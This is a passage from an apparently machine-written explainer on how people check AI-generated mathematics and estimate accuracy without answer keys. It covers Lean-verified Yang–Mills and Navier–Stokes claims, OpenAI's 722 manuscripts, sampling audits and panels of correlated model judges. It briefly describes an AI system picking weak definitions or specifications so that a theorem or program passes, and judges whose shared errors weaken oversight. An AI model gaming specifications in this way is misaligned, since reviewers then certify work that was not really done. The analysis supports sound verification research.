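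The physicists first checked whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the code agreed with the written version, rather than starting with the 1,147 pages. Their progress report of 3 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), describes these checks as under way. A week later they declared themselves satisfied and released the Lean proof. They kept back the written proof, which they said they "do not claim to fully understand", according to Mint.

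That admission is less damaging here because the kernel had already checked the steps. For an ordinary proof, it would make the referees' approval almost worthless. The committee had to understand the theorem and its definitions well enough to say what the steps proved, which is a much smaller task, though it still needed specialists.

It also found that the formal theorem OpenAI had originally offered was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory, as Douglas and colleagues disclosed in a statement on 25 November. Lean had accepted the proof of that theorem, and further checking by the kernel would not have revealed the weakness. The committee wrote stronger tests of its own, and the submission passed them.

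By then, the committee's secrecy had caused much controversy. Hindustan Times describes mathematicians' complaints that withholding new results makes needless errors more likely and can create an illusion of progress. Douglas and colleagues replied that a short delay lets reviewers publish a result together with an account of what it establishes. But they accepted that the group applying such a policy shouldn't also set it, and they released all the remaining material, including the written proof. They marked each item as unassessed, so they don't vouch for the written proof.

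### The dispute over "existence"

Critics of the announcement raise the more basic objection that OpenAI proved a weak kind of existence excluded by the official problem, and that it was wrong to call its result the existence part of the prize problem.

Physicists usually construct a theory of this kind by starting with approximations. They replace continuous space-time with a grid of points in a finite box, where the calculations are well defined. They then try to show that the results approach a limit as the grid becomes finer and the box larger. A compactness argument shows that some sequence of these approximations has a limit, but by itself it may establish very little about the limit's properties.

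A limit can lack a property that every approximation has. The numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are all positive, but their limit is zero. Jaffe and Witten discuss an example from physics, a theory simpler than Yang–Mills in which particles interact in every approximation. Mathematicians have proved that the interaction disappears in the limit in five or more dimensions, and there is strong evidence that it also does in four. So even if a sequence of Yang–Mills approximations is proved to have a limit, the particles in the limiting theory might not interact.

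Jaffe and Witten rule this out in a footnote. They accept existence by compactness as a solution only if the proof also establishes properties of the limit, "such as the existence of a mass gap and the axioms". The axioms are basic requirements for a quantum theory, for example that its energy is never negative and that events too far apart to affect each other are independent. Elsewhere they ask that the theory behave at short distances as physicists' standard calculations predict.

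The critics say that OpenAI has established neither the mass gap nor anything comparable, so its result falls under the exclusion. The committee holds that the theorem, having passed the stronger tests, shows that Yang–Mills theory exists. Its view carries some weight because one of its members, Jaffe, helped to write the exclusion. Witten, who isn't on the committee, told Mint that the proof was a "very important milestone", but that doesn't mean it meets the terms of the prize.

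The footnote supports neither side completely. It excludes proofs that use compactness only if they fail to establish enough about the limit. If "such as" introduces examples, proving the axioms and some other important properties might be enough. But it can also mean that a proof has to include both the mass gap and the axioms, in which case solving the existence part requires solving most of the mass gap part too.

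Lean can't settle whether the theorem counts as "existence", because both sides can accept that the code is correct and still disagree about that. The official text leaves room for the disagreement. In it, Jaffe and Witten wrote that mathematicians didn't yet have even a precise definition of a four-dimensional quantum gauge theory, the family that includes Yang–Mills theory. OpenAI's models therefore had to produce a definition as well as a proof.

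### When the statement is easier to check than the argument

A formal proof moves the human task from the argument to the statement. How much this helps depends on how hard the statement is to read. Fermat's Last Theorem is the best case. It says that if n is a whole number greater than 2, there are no positive whole numbers a, b and c for which

$$a^n + b^n = c^n$$

Bastounis and colleagues note that Anthropic's formal proof, from September 2026, took 13 million lines of Lean. A teenager could understand the statement it proves, which uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. Thousands of people have used the definitions of these in Lean's library, so someone would almost certainly have noticed an error in them by now.

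The Navier–Stokes statement is harder to check. It is about a page long, and a reader has to check how the code defines "smooth", how quickly the force must fade at great distances, and what counts as a solution. These are standard ideas and the official problem statement defines them, so a mathematician who knows both the subject and Lean can compare the code with the official statement line by line. For Yang–Mills, there was no agreed formal version to compare the code with, and five eminent physicists had to devise new tests before they were satisfied.

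Tests like theirs are useful even for simple definitions. Someone who doubts a definition of "prime" can ask Lean to prove that 7 is prime and that 9 is not. If the definition actually describes odd numbers, the second proof will fail. A definition that passes many such tests may still be wrong in a case that nobody tried, but each test is a formal proof, so its result is not in doubt.

It also helps if people agree on the formal statement before anyone looks for a proof, because an AI system can then change only the proof. A system that writes both can choose, even by accident, a definition that makes the theorem easier to prove, and reviewers then have to check what it left out.

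The same difficulty arises with software, which de Moura created Lean to verify. A programmer might ask for a proof that a sorting program always returns its results in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that requirement, because an empty list is never out of order. The programmer also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. Those two conditions are enough for sorting, but nobody has a complete list of conditions for a task like writing a doctor's note, so there is no statement for a program to check.

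## First Proof and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts: when experts are the only check

Most mathematical proofs have no formal version, so specialists have to check them by reading them. AI systems can now write proofs much faster than specialists can read them, and a wrong proof may look as polished as a right one. Expert reading was tested on ten questions in February 2026 and on hundreds of papers in October.

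### Ten questions with sealed answers

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions that had come up in their own research. One is whether every network contains a fairly large set of points that are, in a precise sense, only weakly connected to one another. The eleven mathematicians had solved each question in about five pages or less but had never posted the solutions. They encrypted their answers and released them on 13 February, about a week after the questions.

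When answers are sealed, somebody already knows a solution, and a system can't have memorised it. But each answer is a whole proof, and a question may have several correct proofs, so an expert has to read every attempt. The organisers had no formal grading scheme, and *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), their later paper, confirms that they didn't grade the first round or enforce any rules about how people used AI systems. So there are no official scores for February, only the participants' claims and comments from experts who read their attempts.

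Abouzaid and colleagues describe the questions as a sample of what mathematicians are really working on. The questions did come from such work, but the organisers needed short proofs and one-page statements, and they had tried about 20 questions on AI systems before choosing these ten. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that in the organisers' own tests, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten questions, but only two held up, so a confident presentation was very weak evidence that a proof was correct.

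### Six likely solutions become five

OpenAI published attempts at all ten questions on 14 February, using a model that was still in training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that, based on expert feedback, at least six had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reduced this to five. Based on the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians, the company now believed its answer to problem 2 was wrong.

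One reversal is weak evidence of how often experts are wrong, but conditions here were unusually good for catching mistakes. The problem had a known solution, and several people were looking for mistakes within days. A reviewer of an open problem has no solution to compare with. Experts are also more convincing when they reject a proof than when they accept it, because someone who finds a gap can show it to everyone else, whereas the reliability of "I found no mistake" depends on how hard the reader looked.

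It is also unclear how much of the work the model did alone. OpenAI says its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, and asked the model to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented. For some problems, people chose the best of a few attempts to publish. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of solving it at least once in five. A person who can recognise the correct attempt can then publish it, but a user who asks once will usually get a wrong proof. OpenAI acknowledged that the process fell short of a properly controlled evaluation.

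For the second round, the organisers ran ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems that academic teams had built on publicly available models, and had experts grade the proofs. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, report that at least seven of the ten new problems received a passing grade for at least one system, though no single system necessarily solved all seven. On three problems, the argument differed from the known solution, so a grader comparing it with the official proof might have marked it wrong. Several solutions gave so little credit to the earlier work they used that the graders would have considered it plagiarism if a person had done it.

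### 722 manuscripts in one day

First Proof had about one problem per organiser. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. A group can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two used a construction from that manuscript. The company also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to a corrected citation. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI's own audit or outside experts found the problems, but the company's checks before publication had missed them.

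Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a formal proof by 11 October. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives the same figure and attributes it to OpenAI's repository. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* quotes a different figure from a company representative, who said that about 50 per cent of the results were released without full verification. The repository's figure is better to use because it is more exact and it is clear what was counted. By that figure, people still have to check about 58 per cent of the main results.

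Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI said it had confirmed its next three major results, including the Yang–Mills proof, in Lean, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yapay zeka modelleri matematik, bilgisayar bilimi ve fizikte üç bilimsel sonuca*.

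Some specialists couldn't get far enough into the papers to look for mistakes. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the ones he looked at had better citations of other people's work.

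A proof that specialists can't follow may still be correct, but for now it is beyond human judgement. Asking another AI system doesn't easily settle the question. Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and the model's reply described at least one of the best-known results as "a serious hallucination". A weaker model may reply this way because it has found a mistake or because it can't follow a correct argument.

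### Praise and protest

Many mathematicians were still impressed. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros in a certain region. This is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis but would still be a major advance. "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal," wrote Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era and surpassed even the Navier–Stokes result. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, had already said that AI systems had gone from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a leading researcher within a year, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*.

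Others objected to how OpenAI had released the work. The Association for Human Mathematics said that publishing over 700 files at once was a display of power rather than scholarship, and asked mathematicians to stop working with the company. El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica* reports that 27 Fields medallists had signed an open letter in September criticising AI companies for using open problems to measure their models.

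Most of this criticism concerns the effect on mathematics and could be fair even if every proof were correct. The praise depends more on correctness. Kontorovich's comparison with a Fields Medal, for instance, is justified only if the proof is correct.

### From a pile of results to a success rate

Even if every manuscript turns out to be right, anyone who wants to use the model would still need to know how often it succeeds. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) sets out what a claim about mathematical ability has to specify, including the cost, the amount of human supervision, the kind of task, the success rate and the quality of the results. A list of successes leaves out the success rate. When OpenAI announced ten results in August, the programmer Willison (2026) noted that there was no information on how many other problems the company had spent money on without solving.

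The October release gives more information. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model, and its success rate on them is

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{correct and published} + \text{correct but unpublished}}{\text{problems posed}}$$

If each of the 372 groups solves a different problem and all are correct, the published results alone give a success rate of 372/4,000, or 9.3 per cent. The true rate would be lower if some are wrong or make only partial progress. It would be higher if the model solved problems that OpenAI left out. This is possible because International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the company published the results it judged significant enough. OpenAI says thousands of problems remain unsolved. If that means at least 2,000, the success rate is at most 50 per cent. So even if every published proof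 is right, the rate could be from about 9 to 50 per cent.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has asked OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. A count of them wouldn't show how hard they were, since a model that solves nearly all the routine problems and none of the famous ones can have the same overall success rate as one that solves a few of each. Some of the questions were so specialised that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI didn't answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. If the model did pose some of the problems, it may have favoured ones it could solve.

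The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine unpaid mathematicians who independently advise AI companies, had asked for most of this information a week earlier. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommends that a company report how it chose its problems, how many others of comparable difficulty its models failed to solve, the prompts it used, and the cost of each result. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI gave the number of problems and an average cost, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but not the prompts or the computing time for each problem.

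OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. That would make the results easier to interpret than the Navier–Stokes proof, which took thousands of agents. Sutherland told *Scientific American* that people should treat the claim as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the results.

Failures matter for correctness too, because picking results from a large pool makes expert review less reliable. Suppose a model writes a proof for each of 4,000 problems and only 200 of the proofs are right. Reviewers accept 95 per cent of right proofs and mistakenly accept 5 per cent of wrong ones. They then accept

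$$0.95 \times 200 = 190 \text{ right proofs} \quad\text{and}\quad 0.05 \times 3{,}800 = 190 \text{ wrong ones}$$

so half the accepted proofs are wrong, although the reviewers are right 95 per cent of the time. If the model had instead written 200 right proofs and 200 wrong ones, the same reviewers would have accepted only ten wrong ones. These numbers are invented, but they show why a reader who sees only the accepted proofs can't tell how far to trust them.

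### Auditing a random sample

The 17 manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew or revised make up 2.4 per cent of the release. This isn't an error rate, because nobody had carefully checked all the others. Checking a random sample would be enough to estimate one. If each manuscript takes a specialist a week, a sample of 30 would take seven months of work, compared with about 14 years for all 722.

Suppose that specialists audit 30 manuscripts drawn at random and three turn out to be wrong. The best single estimate of the error rate is 10 per cent. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with this result, take the rate p at which three or fewer failures would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time:

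$$\sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{30}{k} p^k (1-p)^{30-k} = 0.025 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx 26.5\%$$

The lowest failure rate consistent with the audit is about 2.1 per cent, at which three or more failures would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent confidence, therefore, between about 15 and about 190 of the 722 manuscripts could be wrong. It would still be safe to say that "most of the results are right". An audit of 300 manuscripts with 30 failures would narrow the range to within about four percentage points of 10 per cent, but would take nearly six years of specialists' time.

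The auditors also have to decide what to do with papers they can't follow. Suppose there are five among the remaining 27. The number of failures could then be anywhere from three, if all five are right, to eight, if all five are wrong. Allowing for this and for chance widens the estimated range of the failure rate to between 2 and 46 per cent. Leaving these papers out would be a mistake, since a muddled paper may be more likely to contain an error.

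Even a random audit counts only the errors that the auditors notice. They would need to check any paper that a manuscript relies on, because one mistake can spread, as the sign error did. Sampling formalised and unformalised results separately would also make sense, since the auditors would mainly have to check the statements of the formalised ones.

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts. He found seven of them relevant, and only one was formally verified. But he chose papers close to his own field, and a relevant paper may still be wrong. His reading is useful evidence of how interesting specialists will find the results, but we can't use it to estimate the error rate for the whole collection.

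### A random sample of conjectures

Jenne and colleagues apply the same idea to the first step, choosing the problems. They collected conjectures from recent mathematics papers, drew 200 papers at random and took one conjecture from each. GPT-5.6 Sol tried the conjectures first, and stronger models then tried those left unresolved. A typical attempt cost less than $2.

The models produced purported solutions for 125 of the 200, with 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. A fresh copy of the model that had produced each answer then reviewed it, and 84 per cent of the answers passed, or about 105, just over half the full sample of 200. Unlike the October release, this study counts every failure. But no expert checked the successes, and the reviewing model may have missed the same errors as the solver. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes another system for research mathematics, also reports on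 all 33 problems the system attempted.

Some of the counterexamples were correct only in a narrow sense. In one, the model refuted a conjecture about networks by using a network with a single point, which it labelled a "literal counterexample". The mathematicians who proposed the conjecture probably just forgot to exclude that case. Even a formal proof of the counterexample wouldn't show that it settles the question they meant to ask.

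The rate of just over half isn't directly comparable with the 9.3 per cent from OpenAI's release. A conjecture in a paper from last spring may have had little attention from anyone but its authors, whereas OpenAI's results include claims about problems that many people have worked on for decades.

### Whether the system did the work itself

Experts are also the main check on originality. The ten results that OpenAI announced in August all had Lean proofs, so correctness was hardly in dispute. OpenAI had originally said that there had been no progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes how specialists recognised some of the ideas.

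One result gives a better limit on how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of very high dimension. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said its proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper of his, which OpenAI's paper presented as its own. Another result is about groups, which mathematicians use to study symmetry. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge and colleagues found that its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

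Miller accused OpenAI of research misconduct. Fournier-Facio blamed the company's publicity and thought its mathematicians had done their best to give credit. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the results' correctness and would make small updates to the paper. It also changed the claim about a decade without progress. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the company's system generated the arguments and that people helped prepare the manuscripts.

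The missing citations are a serious fault in a scientific paper, but they count less against the system's ability, because mathematicians also build on each other's work and nobody else had combined these ideas. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". The dispute does weaken the claim that the system overcame an obstacle that had stopped everyone for ten years.

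In an earlier case, GPT-5 had contributed no new mathematics. An OpenAI manager announced in October 2025 that it had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found the solutions in existing papers that the keeper of the problem list didn't know about.

The Navier–Stokes dispute is harder to settle because it concerns unpublished work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic. He accused OpenAI of building on their work without credit, and Information Age reports that the two alleged the company had accessed their data. OpenAI denies this. Buckmaster also said it remains unclear whether mathematicians had unknowingly given OpenAI's models helpful information while using them, according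 to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*.

No reader can tell from the proof alone whether a system had seen an idea or rediscovered it, because it could write the same argument either way. Reasoning that resembles earlier work might make a reader suspicious, but people often find the same idea independently. Dated drafts, the model's training data and records of what the agents could read would be better evidence, but only OpenAI holds most of it.

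First Proof tried to avoid such disputes by keeping its answers secret, but its organisers had typed their questions into commercial AI systems to test them. Although they turned off the option to share data for training, OpenAI kept the conversations for 30 days.

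## Text classifiers that may outdo their annotators: estimating accuracy without an answer key

Many AI systems are classifiers, programs that sort items such as film reviews into categories. The answer keys used to score them often record only what hired annotators thought, so a classifier that is right where the annotators are wrong loses marks, as in Manheim's chess example. Such errors are hard to prove, because someone who disputes a review's label can usually offer only another opinion, whereas a mathematician who rejects a proof can point to the faulty step. However, statisticians can estimate how often people and programs are right from how often they agree with one another.

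### Certifying a model against the average annotator

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, assume that every item has a correct label that nobody can see. They calculate the highest average accuracy the annotators could have and the lowest accuracy the model could have. If the model's minimum is above the annotators' maximum, the model is better than the average annotator.

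The annotators' maximum comes from how often they agree. Two annotators who are both right must give the same label, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. If each is right on 90 per cent of items and their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 81 per cent. So equally good annotators who agree on only 81 per cent of items can't be right on more than 90 per cent. In general, if K annotators have average accuracy ā, and annotators i and j agree at a rate of q_ij, then

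$$\bar{a} \le U = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} q_{ij}}$$

This requires the annotators to be positively correlated, meaning that each is at least as likely to be right on items another got right as on items in general. The assumption is usually reasonable because some items are easier than others.

The sum includes each annotator's agreement with themselves, which is always 100 per cent, so U is too high when there are few annotators. Xu and colleagues therefore also use a tighter upper limit that leaves these terms out. This limit holds if the annotators are equally accurate, but it can fall below their average accuracy if they aren't. If one annotator is always right on yes-or-no questions and another is right half the time, they agree half the time. The tighter limit is then √0.5, or 71 per cent, although their average accuracy is 75 per cent.

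The model's minimum is its ordinary score against the annotators' majority vote. Where the majority is right, the model agrees with it by being right. Where the majority is wrong, the model agrees only if it gives the same wrong label. Xu and colleagues assume that on those items the model is at least as likely to give the right label as any particular wrong one. It then follows that

$$L = P(\text{model agrees with the majority}) \le P(\text{model is right})$$

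Even a program that guesses at random satisfies this assumption.

Suppose three people label film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, each pair agrees on 81 per cent of them, and a model agrees with the majority on 95 per cent. The two limits are

$$U = \sqrt{\frac{3 \times 1 + 6 \times 0.81}{9}} \approx 0.935 \qquad\text{and}\qquad L = 0.95$$

so the model passes. Researchers often treat the rate at which annotators agree as the highest accuracy a model could reach. In the 2023 version of their paper, Xu and colleagues point out that this is wrong. Here the annotators agree on 81 per cent of the reviews, but the model is right on at least 95 per cent.

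With a small sample, the gap between L and U could be luck. Xu and colleagues allow for this with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over N items is likely to be from its long-run value. They split the gap into two safety margins, t_u for the annotators and t_l for the model, so that

$$L - t_l = \sqrt{U^2 + t_u}, \qquad \text{confidence} = 1 - e^{-2Nt_u^2} - e^{-2Nt_l^2}$$

In the film example, 95 per cent confidence takes about 18,000 reviews, or about 1,800 with the lower limit of 90 per cent.

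Passing this test is a modest achievement, because the "average annotator" is one of the annotators picked at random. If the three people in the example are each right 90 per cent of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority vote is right 97.2 per cent of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). A model that is right 95 per cent of the time beats each of them but is less accurate than their vote. The method puts no upper limit on the accuracy of the vote or of the best annotator, so it can't show that a model beats either one.

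### Results on film reviews and sentence pairs

Xu and colleagues first tried the method on tasks with known answers. Ten online workers looked at 100 computer-generated images and named the most common colour or shape in each. Whether one worker was right was positively correlated with whether another was right on both tasks. On the shape task, for example, a worker was right 54 per cent of the time overall and 59 per cent of the time when another worker was right. The stronger of two models passed the test with more than four workers for colours and more than six for shapes.

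They then applied the method to published results on two collections of text. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank contains sentences from film reviews, which researchers sort into two or five grades of sentiment. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to say whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

| Dataset | Test items | Average annotator, at most (U, then the lower limit) | Best model, at least | Confidence |
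|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, two grades | 1,821 | 96.0% or 93.9% | 97.1% (StructBERT) | 62% |
| Sentiment, five grades | 2,210 | 79.0% or 66.0% | 59.1% | Not certified |
| SNLI | 10,000 | 90.4% or 87.9% | 91.9% (SemBERT) | 99.99% |

The five-grade result doesn't show that the model was worse than the annotators, because its true accuracy could be well above 59.1 per cent and theirs well below 66.

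The confidence figures use the lower limit. With U instead, the same formula gives about 70 per cent for SemBERT and no guarantee for StructBERT. The lower limit is easier to defend here than in the example of the two unequal annotators, because the labels came from a large pool of people, so the sets of labels should be about equally accurate.

It's also debatable whether a film review has a correct label apart from how readers interpret it. If "favourable" just means that most people would read the review that way, a large enough survey establishes the correct label, and no model can be more accurate than the survey. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues more generally that language benchmarks have serious limitations that distort comparisons between people and models.

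### Models that repeat their annotators' mistakes

The assumption about the model is the weaker of the two, because language classifiers usually learn from human labels. If annotators often miss sarcasm, a model trained on their labels may learn to miss it too. It would then be more likely to repeat the majority's mistake on sarcastic reviews than to label them correctly.

This can lead the test to certify a model that is less accurate than its annotators. If the majority in the film example is wrong on 10 per cent of the reviews and the model copies every mistake, the model is right on only 85 per cent of reviews, even though it agrees with the majority on 95 per cent. With the same agreement rates as before, the annotators could be right on 87 per cent on average, and the model would still pass the test.

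Xu and colleagues checked this assumption on the images. On the shape task, when the majority was wrong, the weaker model was right 58 per cent of the time and the stronger one 89 per cent. These figures match 11 and 17 images out of 19, a very small sample. The models had also trained on generated images whose contents were known, so they had no human mistakes to learn. The result is therefore little evidence about a model that learned sentiment from people. Xu and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses the method collect some correct labels to check the assumptions, and they warn that collusion among annotators could invalidate the method.

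Mistakes that annotators share only with one another do less harm, because they make the annotators agree more often, which raises U and makes the test harder to pass.

### Estimating accuracy from three judges

An older method makes a stronger assumption but supports a stronger conclusion. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often the people who fill in medical records make mistakes when the patient's true answer isn't available. The method estimates each person's error rates separately, so it can compare a model with the best annotator.

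The simplest case has three judges and a yes-or-no question. Suppose a model and two doctors, A and B, each say whether a scan shows a disease. Each judge is equally likely to be wrong on healthy and sick patients, and no judge's mistakes are related to another's. If a judge is right with probability a, let c = 2a − 1, so that c is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect judge. The model and doctor A agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives

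$$q_{MA} = a_M a_A + (1-a_M)(1-a_A) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad 2q_{MA} - 1 = c_M c_A$$

Each of the other two pairs gives a similar equation, so there are three equations for three unknowns. Suppose the model agrees with A on 86 per cent of scans and with B on 77 per cent, and the doctors agree with each other on 74 per cent. The products are then 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48, and

$$c_M = \sqrt{\frac{(c_M c_A)(c_M c_B)}{c_A c_B}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.54}{0.48}} = 0.9$$

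The model is therefore right on 95 per cent of scans. The same calculation gives 90 per cent for doctor A and 80 per cent for doctor B. By this estimate, the model is more accurate than both doctors, even though nobody has checked the diagnoses.

Many judges miss a disease more often than they wrongly report it. The full method handles this by using all eight patterns of yes and no that three judges can give. It starts with the majority vote, estimates each judge's error rates as if that vote were right, and takes a new vote that gives better judges more weight. It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing. In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that two judges are enough if they examine two groups of patients, the disease is more common in one group than in the other, and each judge's error rates are the same in both groups.

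The agreement rates alone can't show whether the judges are mostly right or mostly wrong. Judges who were right on 5, 10 and 20 per cent of scans would agree exactly as often as those in the example. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the method to language models that mark other models' outputs, assumes that the majority is right. This assumption is sensible for ordinary tasks, but on questions beyond human judgement the majority may well be wrong.

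A more common difficulty is that judges make the same mistakes. Suppose the two doctors are as accurate as before but now tend to miss the same tumours, so they agree on 84 per cent of scans instead of 74. The estimated accuracies are then 98 per cent for doctor A, 88 per cent for the model and 86 per cent for doctor B. The model is still the most accurate of the three, but the doctors' shared mistakes make it appear ten points less accurate than doctor A.

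### How often language models share mistakes

Researchers would like to use panels of language models as judges because they are much cheaper than experts, but the models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

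Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for the others. Weaker models scored too high because mistakes they shared with the key counted as correct, and stronger models scored too low.

Accurate models agree often anyway, so a fair measure has to allow for that. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82 per cent of questions. In its simplest form, the measure that Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on is

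$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

If these two models agree on 91 per cent of questions, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. In their example of how this affects marking, Qwen2.5-72B, working without a key, marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had a key, the smaller Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51.

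Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how much a panel loses through shared mistakes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Nine models from seven companies had a correlation of 0.39 on a set of sentence pairs similar to SNLI, so they were worth about 2.2 judges. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 2.6. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same error rates would reach a majority accuracy of 94 per cent, but the panel reached 72. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent for independent judges.

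Dawid and Skene's method did not fix this. It was right on 70.7 per cent of the pairs, slightly less than a simple majority vote. On two other sets of language questions, it was about as accurate as the vote or slightly more accurate.

Kohli's answer key for the sentence pairs was the majority label of 100 people. Some of the models' shared "mistakes" could therefore be correct answers that the people got wrong, or answers to ambiguous pairs. That can't be the whole explanation, because the nine models were worth only 2.0 independent judges on RewardBench, where the task is to choose the better of two responses and the key doesn't come from a vote.

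Newer models also make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each was right on 91 to 93 per cent, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together, the three models provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

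### Where agreement is still good evidence

These methods work best when mistakes come from slips or random noise. Two typists copying the same list of numbers will rarely mistype the same digit in the same way, so if their copies match, both are probably right. Sources that use different information are also less likely to make the same mistakes. A blood test and a scan can each miss a disease for unrelated physical reasons, and a program trained on patients' later diagnoses is less likely to repeat radiologists' mistakes than one trained on the radiologists' readings.

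Judgements about language are further from this ideal, though people seem to be more independent than models. Kohli estimates that ten human labels carry as much information as four to six independent ones, depending on the dataset. Mixing different kinds of model can also help. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones, which made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. The larger panel's majority vote was right on 91.5 per cent of pairs, up from 90.0, but the three models from different companies reached 93.3 per cent.

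The hardest questions are the least suitable for estimating accuracy from annotators' agreement. If one specialist misses a subtle gap in a proof, others with the same training are likely to miss it too, so their agreement adds little to the first opinion.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure each judge's accuracy and find mistakes the judges share. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) also uses a few labels to calibrate a panel of models. But a judge's error rates can depend on what it is reading, so testers can't assume that rates measured on one system's outputs apply to another's (*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, 2026). That paper recommends correcting a score only if the trusted examples cover the kind of output under test, and otherwise reporting a range. For outputs beyond human judgement, the trusted examples will mostly come from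 easier questions, so the range may be too wide to show whether the system is better than people.

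## Debate before a weaker judge: helping people assess what they cannot check alone

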